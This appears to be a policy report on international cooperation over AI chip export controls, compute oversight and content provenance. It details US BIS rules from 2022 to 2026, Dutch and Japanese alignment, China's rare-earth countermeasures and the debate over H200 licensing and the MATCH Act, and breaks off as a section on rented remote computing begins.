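# International cooperation on AI chip export controls, compute oversight and content provenance

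## The three proposals and the case for agreeing on them between states

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly through national law, but AI chips, rented computing power and AI-made media all cross borders. Analysts have therefore tried to work out which parts of AI policy states need to agree on and which each state can handle alone. Three candidates for international agreement come up often. The first is export controls on AI chips, which require a government licence before the chips leave the country or before a foreign buyer passes them on. The second is compute oversight, in which an authority learns who uses very large amounts of computing power and for what. The third is content provenance, which is information about where a picture, recording or video came from and how people changed it.

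If a distributor orders two hundred servers containing American-designed chips and promises to run them in its own country, an export control requires the seller to apply for a licence. An official then has to judge whether the distributor will keep its promise. The official's main worry is diversion, meaning that the distributor might quietly resell the servers to a buyer whose own application would have failed.

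That buyer could also rent the hardware where it is. Compute providers, the companies that own data centres and rent out computing power, let customers run work on machines in another country without anything passing through customs. Compute oversight would require providers to establish who the customer really is, as a bank must when it opens an account (a know-your-customer, or KYC, rule), and to report very large jobs to an authority.

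Someone might use an AI generator from one country to make a video of a finance minister announcing that the banks will stay shut on Monday, then post it on a platform from another. People in a third country who see it must then decide whether to queue at a cash machine. Under a provenance scheme, the generator would attach a signed record of the video's origin or hide a watermark in the picture for a detector to read. This helps those viewers only if the platform keeps the record or watermark and their phones can show it.

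### Chips, compute and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. They outperform ordinary processors on this work by several orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Compute means computing power, measured either in chips or in the operations they perform.

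One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster of chips able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need five million seconds, or about 58 days, to complete the Grok 4 run.

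Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A legal threshold set in FLOP therefore tends to cover more models each year unless it is revised. The world's total AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

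### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its chips but outsources most of the manufacturing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the suppliers named in Nvidia's 2026 annual filing. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea fabricate the chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one part, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the finished systems. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

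A shortage at any one step delays the whole chip. Epoch AI traced the components quarter by quarter and found that packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90 per cent share alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000, or 8,100, and its small rivals add a little more.

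| Step | Main suppliers | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (accelerators) | Nvidia | about 86% | not available |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% | not available |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | three largest providers | 63% together | 1,410 |

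The figures are 2025 market shares that Akimitsu compiled in July 2026, and some are based on analysts' estimates. By these figures, the chokepoints are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. China also holds one, because it produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

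Akimitsu also explains why states use licences and bans to fight over such inputs. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only about 1 per cent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price does little harm, but losing the supply altogether stops production.

### What makes compute governable

Sastry and eighteen co-authors asked why a government that wants to steer AI should start with the hardware. They compared AI's four inputs (data, algorithms, compute and skilled people) on how easily an authority can detect each one, exclude someone from it and measure it, and on how few suppliers control it. Compute rated high on all four properties, and no other input rated high on any.

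Large-scale computing is detectable because it takes up space and uses a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI has no power to inspect data centres, yet by September 2026 the map in its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. But satellite pictures do not show what the chips inside are calculating or for whom. The owner of the data centre has to supply that information, which is why oversight of compute providers is also needed.

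Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, by disconnecting it if necessary, and only one customer can occupy it at a time. Once an algorithm has been published, however, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Trained models are similarly hard to contain, because people can copy them, share them online or steal them, and then run them on far fewer chips than the training took. This is Sastry and colleagues' main argument for acting early, while a developer still needs thousands of chips in one place.

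Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted, and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. An official can write a rule in those units, which is hard to do for talent. But training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, as the same paper concedes, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, is the one most likely to fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it a structural contingency: export controls, chip registries and supply-chain monitoring are feasible because a handful of firms make advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those firms. On that view, the window for governing AI through hardware is limited, and its length depends more on Chinese chipmaking than on diplomacy.

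### Four reasons to agree, and where they apply

None of this shows that states need to agree with one another. A government that can easily control chips by itself may have less need for a treaty. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) took up the question in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. They started from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues can do without it. They then assessed nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models against four factors that give states a reason to internationalise a policy, that is, to move it from separate national rules to joint rules, standards or institutions.

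The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same four reasons, along with three drawbacks of joint rules: the loss of national sovereignty, less room for states to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations among governments that want different things. A joint rule is worthwhile only in policy areas where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

**Cross-border externalities** arise when activity under one state's rules helps or harms people in another state. All three proposals involve them. A careless licensing office in one country can let through chips that strengthen a military its neighbours fear. A compute provider may rent chips in one country to a customer in a second, whose model then does damage in a third country that has no authority over the other two. In the example of the finance minister video, the bank run costs the generator's home government nothing.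 Chip controls also create an externality themselves, because the buyers they shut out live abroad and have no vote on them.

**Regulatory arbitrage** means that firms move to wherever the rules are laxest. *AI regulation*, a study of competition between regulators, models it as a sequential game. A government first restricts conduct it considers harmful. Companies then either adapt or move the activity outside its jurisdiction. The government can tolerate some evasion or seek a regime that spans several jurisdictions.

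The case for agreement between states is clearest for compute providers, because a customer who dislikes one country's questions can open an account in another the same afternoon. Evading export controls on physical chips takes longer, because somebody has to find a front company, a freight route and a warehouse. A forger can avoid provenance marks by picking a generator that doesn't add them. A joint rule would reduce the number of such tools but not eliminate them, since people can run openly released models on their own machines and leave the marking out.

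**Uneven governance capacity** means that some states want to enforce a rule but lack the staff or knowledge to do it. Malaysia, for example, began requiring permits to export or transship AI chips in July 2025. But according to Fulcrum, a Singapore-based site that analyses Southeast Asia, several regulators in the region still lack the expertise to trace ownership through layers of companies and check who really uses the chips in a fast-growing data-centre industry. The US government is also pressing these regulators to show results.

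Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Foreign firms therefore hold most of the records that a regulator in a small country would want, and without an agreement the regulator has little means of getting them. With a common standard for provenance, an election office or a local newspaper would not need to build a forensic laboratory, provided that the tools are cheap. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for shared technical protocols in AI regulation, warns that standards can otherwise favour the largest companies and shut out firms from poorer countries.

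**Interoperability** means that one country's system works with another's. According to the safety report, incompatible national standards split markets or make safety measures less effective. Provenance depends on interoperability more than the other two proposals do, because a signed record is nearly useless to a viewer abroad if only systems in its country of origin can read it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that existing standards bodies such as ISO and IEC make national authentication technologies work together.

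Compute oversight needs a more modest kind of compatibility: two authorities must count operations the same way and mean the same thing by "customer". *Position* points out that, without such compatibility, the same AI system can count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, so its maker pays for two assessments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chip makers, too, would rather meet one multilateral standard than run several compliance lines if governments start to require built-in control features.

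### The verdict on chips, and the analysts who disagree

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from internationalisation in five of their nine areas: compute-provider oversight, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. In the other four (data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation), they found the benefits "lower or mixed". Data provenance concerns a model's training material, whereas content provenance concerns its output. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the institutes that worked on the study, concludes that states should handle the lower-scoring areas nationally, or with less internationalisation.

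"Chip distribution" is broader than "export controls". Governments affect who gets chips by subsidising access and building public computing centres as well as by refusing licences, and Sastry and colleagues discuss spreading compute across countries as a policy option in its own right. The verdict therefore covers the whole question of who gets chips, and it does not show that allies gain nothing from coordinating their export controls.

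Still, it is easy to see why chips would come out lower. Every state that adopts a provenance standard gets some use from it, and each extra country that checks cloud customers leaves evaders with one fewer place to go. An export control sorts countries into those that may buy and those that may not, and the second group has no reason to sign. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, objects to this sorting in the American controls because one state ranks all the others, no international rule governs the ranking, and a country that dislikes its rank has no forum to contest it. A global agreement would have to address that complaint, and doing so would probably weaken the control.

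Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung, Konstantin Pilz and Robert Trager co-wrote both papers, describing compute as unusually governable in one and ranking chip distribution low for joint action in the other. The two positions are compatible if the concentration of the supply chain lets a few governments act without the rest.

Other analysts want joint chip controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would turn the existing controls into a shared regime. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN to set the technical limits, maintain the list of controlled chips and classify buyers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to work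 with other nations to control chip-making equipment as well as chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that there are few enough factories to make it feasible to track every new chip from fabrication to installation and to refuse by default any transfer outside the regime.

The basic case for acting jointly is that a control fails if another supplier fills the gap. The buyer still gets the goods, and the country that refused only loses the sale. The strength of this argument depends on who the other supplier would be, which varies along the supply chain. For lithography machines and memory, the suppliers that matter are Dutch and South Korean, so a purely American ban is incomplete unless those governments join or the United States finds a way to bind their companies. For finished AI chips, by contrast, four of the five vendors in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*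 are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. The most likely substitute for an American chip in China is a Chinese one, and no agreement among allies can forbid that sale.

Controls may even speed up the development of a substitute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each further restriction on compute gives adversaries more incentive to build their own computing industry. Sastry and colleagues note the counterargument that China was working towards independence in chips long before the American controls of October 2022. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, is sceptical of the controls. It advises the United States and its partners to stop treating chips as a permanent chokepoint and to add other measures,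 including compute thresholds.

In November 2026 the replacement was still far from complete. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. For now, the case for joint controls is strongest for the machines and memory China would need to close that gap, and weaker for finished chips, which the United States can largely withhold by itself.

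## US chip export controls and the search for matching rules abroad, 2022 to 2026

The United States acted before it had any ally's agreement. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's use of supercomputers and AI to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. The agency expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

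The same rule covered the machines that make advanced chips. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the machine they were servicing fell outside American export law. As its one concession to allies, BIS promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea both run such plants.

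BIS described its chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral export control regime adopted one. The obvious forum was the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so nobody expected it to adopt a control soon. Washington instead extended its own law to foreign companies and persuaded the few governments whose companies mattered most to adopt matching controls.

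### Reaching chips made in other countries

Nvidia's chips come out of factories in Taiwan, and a rule about goods leaving American ports would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by treating some foreign-made goods as if they were American. Under the 2022 version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip needs a US licence when it meets three conditions:

- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product.
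- Its performance reaches the limit in the American control list.
- The seller knows that the chip, or something containing it, is going to China.

The United States can withhold finished chips largely by itself, without a treaty or the consent of the country where the factory stands, because almost every advanced chip factory outside China depends on machines built with American technology. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan that uses these machines, the foundry needs the US government's permission to ship the order, even though no American firm is a party to the contract.

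A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might travel on to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most of these destinations, but a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the control by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country such as Kazakhstan.

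### How the rule measures a chip

The performance limit uses a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these computations make up most of an AI chip's work. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count this way, so in practice an official multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

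Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, so its TPP is about 2,400, half the limit.

The score includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is the same at either length, and the manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the higher speed. A chip reaches the limit at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

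Manufacturers can also use any published limit to work out what they may still sell. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of its best chips but had slower connections. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop companies from buying several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then released the H20, which has a much slower processor than an H100 but more memory bandwidth. TPP does not measure memory. The speed of inference, which means running a finished model for users, often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data than on how fast it can calculate, so the H20 was considerably more useful to Chinese companies than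 one would expect from its TPP.

### What it took to bring in the Netherlands and Japan

The largest American makers of chipmaking machines lost Chinese orders in October 2022, but American law did not reach far enough to stop ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan from selling to China. In a comment on the BIS rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

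The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, its most advanced, out of China since 2019, after an American lobbying campaign. But ASML still sold China the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light. A skilled chipmaker can print fairly advanced circuits with these older machines by exposing the same wafer several times, though this costs more and causes more defects.

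Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish its text. The two allies then wrote separate rules, neither of which named China. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines on 1 September.

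The Dutch rule took effect 329 days after the American one, although the two countries are close allies and the rule covered a short list of goods from a handful of companies. Washington had some advantages in the talks, since it had already imposed losses on its own firms and ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. In October 2023 BIS used that American content to claim control over two older ASML models that the Dutch rule had left out. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, which gave Washington the restriction it wanted and returned the decisions to The Hague. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the Dutch as having mostly yielded to American pressure, criticising the restrictions in 2023 but adopting their own that year and tightening them several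 times since.

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines but exempted a group of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan. The extended rule therefore did not apply to countries with comparable controls of their own.

### The three-tier rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration greatly expanded the controls by issuing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost anywhere in the world. It also put export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models for the first time.

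The rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners in the first tier could buy more or less freely. China, Russia and the other countries under arms embargo, in the third tier, could expect refusal. Most of the world was in the second tier, where each country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each, enough for one or two large data centres at the time. Companies that met American security standards could build beyond the ceiling, which gave second-tier countries a reason to accept those standards.

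The tiers would have made diversion through third countries harder, but no ally had agreed to the ranking. Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the second, although goods move within the EU's single market without customs checks. The European Commission objected the same day. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warned that second-tier countries might band together and chart a "Third Way".

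Industry objected that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken American firms' position, and that competitors would fill the gap and eventually catch up, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) records that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement. The agency's stated reasons included damage to relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. It is hard to judge how much the foreign protest influenced the decision, since a new president was in office and American chip companies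 also wanted the rule withdrawn.

The rule remained law for the next eighteen months, but nobody enforced it. BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency dropped the tiers, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so American law still applies to a controlled chip from a foreign factory, whatever country it is going to.

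### Licensing the H20 and the H200

While retreating from controls on friendly countries, the Trump administration also began to relax the controls on China, after first tightening them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from such sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent.

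Unlike the H20, the H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, and it has more and faster memory. The rule that put the decision into effect, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips above the 4,800 TPP limit still need a licence, but applicants now have a realistic chance of getting one for China if the chip is below the new limits.

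The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network, and the applicant lists the remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
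- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment on American soil.

Most of these conditions protect American supply. Those meant to limit what happens in China rely on the Chinese buyer's own screening, which American officials have little means of inspecting. Oddly, the rule also gives case-by-case review to an H200 going to a Chinese company's data centre in China, while the same chip going to that company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

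*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, describes the decision as trading "strict exclusion for managed access". BIS expected the decision to add only about 100 applications a year.

Chinese buyers showed less interest in the H200 than either side in Washington had predicted. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

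### Rare earths as a counter-weapon

China could not match the American controls with chips of its own, so it required licenses to export certain materials, starting with gallium in 2023. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it added seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and precision machinery. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of several of them, and factories in Europe, Japan and the United States began to run short of magnets within weeks.

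At the end of September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later China announced controls that closely resembled the foreign direct product rule. They covered more rare earths and would require manufacturers outside China to get a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. China would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case.

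Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government suspended its new rule for a year. The April licensing stayed in place. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027. China's threat to withhold materials made the United States shelve an export control already in force. As a result, American allies such as the Netherlands and Japan must now consider what their own manufacturers buy from China when they tighten their controls.

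### The case for denial

Supporters of tight controls base their case on what the chips are used for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI and the compute it needs, and only incidentally about semiconductors. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and experts expect leading models to need millions by 2030. If they are right, a country with far fewer chips will fall further behind as the requirement grows, even if its own chip factories improve.

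On this view, China cannot make up the difference at home for some years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, considers a scenario generous to Huawei, in which the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would equal only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total AI computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would fall even as Huawei's output rose fivefold, because Nvidia sells more chips each year and each one is more powerful.

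American sales could therefore matter more than anything Huawei does. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, studied the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. The institute estimated that if there were no exports to China and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If Washington approved the B30A, the advantage would fall to less than 4 times. In the most extreme case, with every American chip company selling comparable products to China, China would end up slightly ahead.

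The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell chips, but IFP estimates that Blackwell's advantage in training is only 1.5-fold after accounting for price. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build an equally capable training cluster with H200s for about 50 per cent more money, which a determined state could pay. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, exports at the maximum the rule allows would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 level. The institute adds that nobody can effectively control who uses the chips once they are in China, and it expects the military to get some of the benefit.

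These estimates show what China could buy, assuming it wants to buy as much as it can. Bessent's remark suggests that it did not want to, so the estimates are best read as upper limits on the effect of licensing.

The argument about timing has become more pressing in 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, describes how the two camps think about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many supporters of tight controls believe that the United States has a short period in which its lead in compute could become decisive. They also support controls for safety reasons. In their view, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough for American companies to slow down, those companies can do so only if China slows down too, and denying China chips is a way to slow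 it without its agreement.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Opponents of the export controls think they are producing the competitor they were supposed to prevent. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others in the industry regard AI self-improvement as one more step in the ordinary development of AI, and see no short window that the United States must exploit. Opponents argue that Chinese developers who use American chips write their software for those chips, help fund American research and would suffer if the supply stopped. Those who cannot get American chips write for Huawei's instead, and every improvement they make helps the next Chinese buyer. On this view, Washington should allow many American chips into China and save the threat of cutting them off until it really needs it.

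The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that US chip controls have bought time since 2022. But it also finds that Chinese companies have learned to get more out of each chip, and that an ecosystem independent of Western suppliers has developed.

Chinese commentators describe the same process in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. One industry analyst expects a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to speed up the move to domestic chips. Another says that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks. The article also reports that SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, raised its monthly capacity from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September 2026. This increase of about 10 per cent covers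 all kinds of chips, most of them unrelated to AI, so it is weak evidence of growth in the supply of AI processors. Even so, the commentators expect the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, and one names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

The scarcity of H200 orders weakens arguments made by both critics and supporters of the controls. Selling chips gives a supplier leverage only if customers install them and come to rely on them, and Chinese customers ordered few H200s even though Washington offered them. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing is trying to forgo American chips to build up its own industry. If so, selling freely would not have kept China dependent, and the controls may have had less to do with its push for self-reliance than their critics believe. Supporters of the controls had warned that Chinese laboratories would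 use H200s to close the gap, which did not happen either.

Chinese companies also had other ways to get American computing power, which is a further reason not to read too much into the order book. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Other Chinese firms rented such chips in data centres abroad until BIS (2026) moved against the practice in November. A company that can obtain or rent a better chip has little reason to go through the H200 licensing procedure. These alternatives also mean that nobody has yet observed what a fully enforced control would do.

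### Two policies and their effect on the gap

Rhodium Group tried to quantify the choice. It measured the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. A gap of 7 means the American total is seven times the Chinese one.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach. Chinese firms may rent American AI compute, but only through the big American cloud companies, so that Washington can monitor the trade and tax it or cut it off. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls strictly. They close off remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. In both scenarios, the result in 2030 depends on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

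| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement gives the larger gap in every column. But this comparison assumes that American policy has no effect on how well China's chip industry does, which is what the two camps disagree about. If the critics are entirely right, strict enforcement produces strong Chinese output and a transactional policy keeps it weak. The figures to compare are then the bottom right one and the one diagonally up and to its left, which are both 5 times. On these estimates, even the critics' strongest assumption makes the two policies equal in 2030, and enforcement still gives a much wider gap in 2027.

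That matters a great deal to someone who expects self-improving AI within a year or two, but little to someone who expects slow progress over decades. The critics would also point out that the table omits the revenue and any leverage from renting to China. A ratio of computing power does not translate directly into a ratio of capability.

The study considers it most likely that Washington will shift back and forth between the two scenarios, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues towards self-reliance. It argues that under either policy the US government first has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, because it must control access before it can bargain with it or deny it.

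### The 2026 argument over chipmaking machines

In the enforcement scenario, the gap in 2030 is 17 or 5, depending on how many chips China can make. China still needs foreign machines to make the best chips, and the United States depends most on its allies to keep those machines out of China. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington must rally its partners to do this. Rhodium Group argues more broadly in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China has a protected home market and enormous production capacity, and that Western countries can match its scale only by pooling their demand and production.

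Members of Congress from both parties have proposed to get that cooperation by setting a deadline. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on the export and servicing of chipmaking machines. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to their companies' equipment. The Dutch rule of 2023 took more than twice that long. Including servicing is sensitive because lithography machines need regular maintenance, so the bill would affect machines that ASML sold to China years ago. In November 2026 Congress was negotiating whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation.

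The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the proposal went "way too far". He objected to its extraterritorial reach and its threat to Dutch sovereignty over national security, and said it would also damage chip industries elsewhere in Europe. According to Stan, he said his government would ask the administration not to enforce the act if Congress passed it.

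The Netherlands has controlled exports of ASML's most advanced machines for years and has repeatedly added to its control list. It disagrees with Washington over who decides what goes on the list and when. A law that made those decisions in advance would take away the power to make them, which the Dutch kept for themselves in 2023. The bill's American supporters reasonably answer that negotiating each addition takes most of a year, and Chinese factories stock up in the meantime. BIS gave the same reason for acting without notice in 2022, when it calculated that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment.

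The Dutch government has since tried to involve the EU in the dispute. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Sjoerdsma planned to raise it with the EU's trade ministers on 30 November, and that ten Dutch lawmakers had submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions. His immediate aim was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, because its inclusion had made it much more likely to pass soon.

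## Rented computing abroad, the Megaspeed affair and the US rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A company that rents computing time in a distant data centre uses the chips over a network and never receives them. Regulators call this remote access, and US export law left most of it unrestricted until November 2026.

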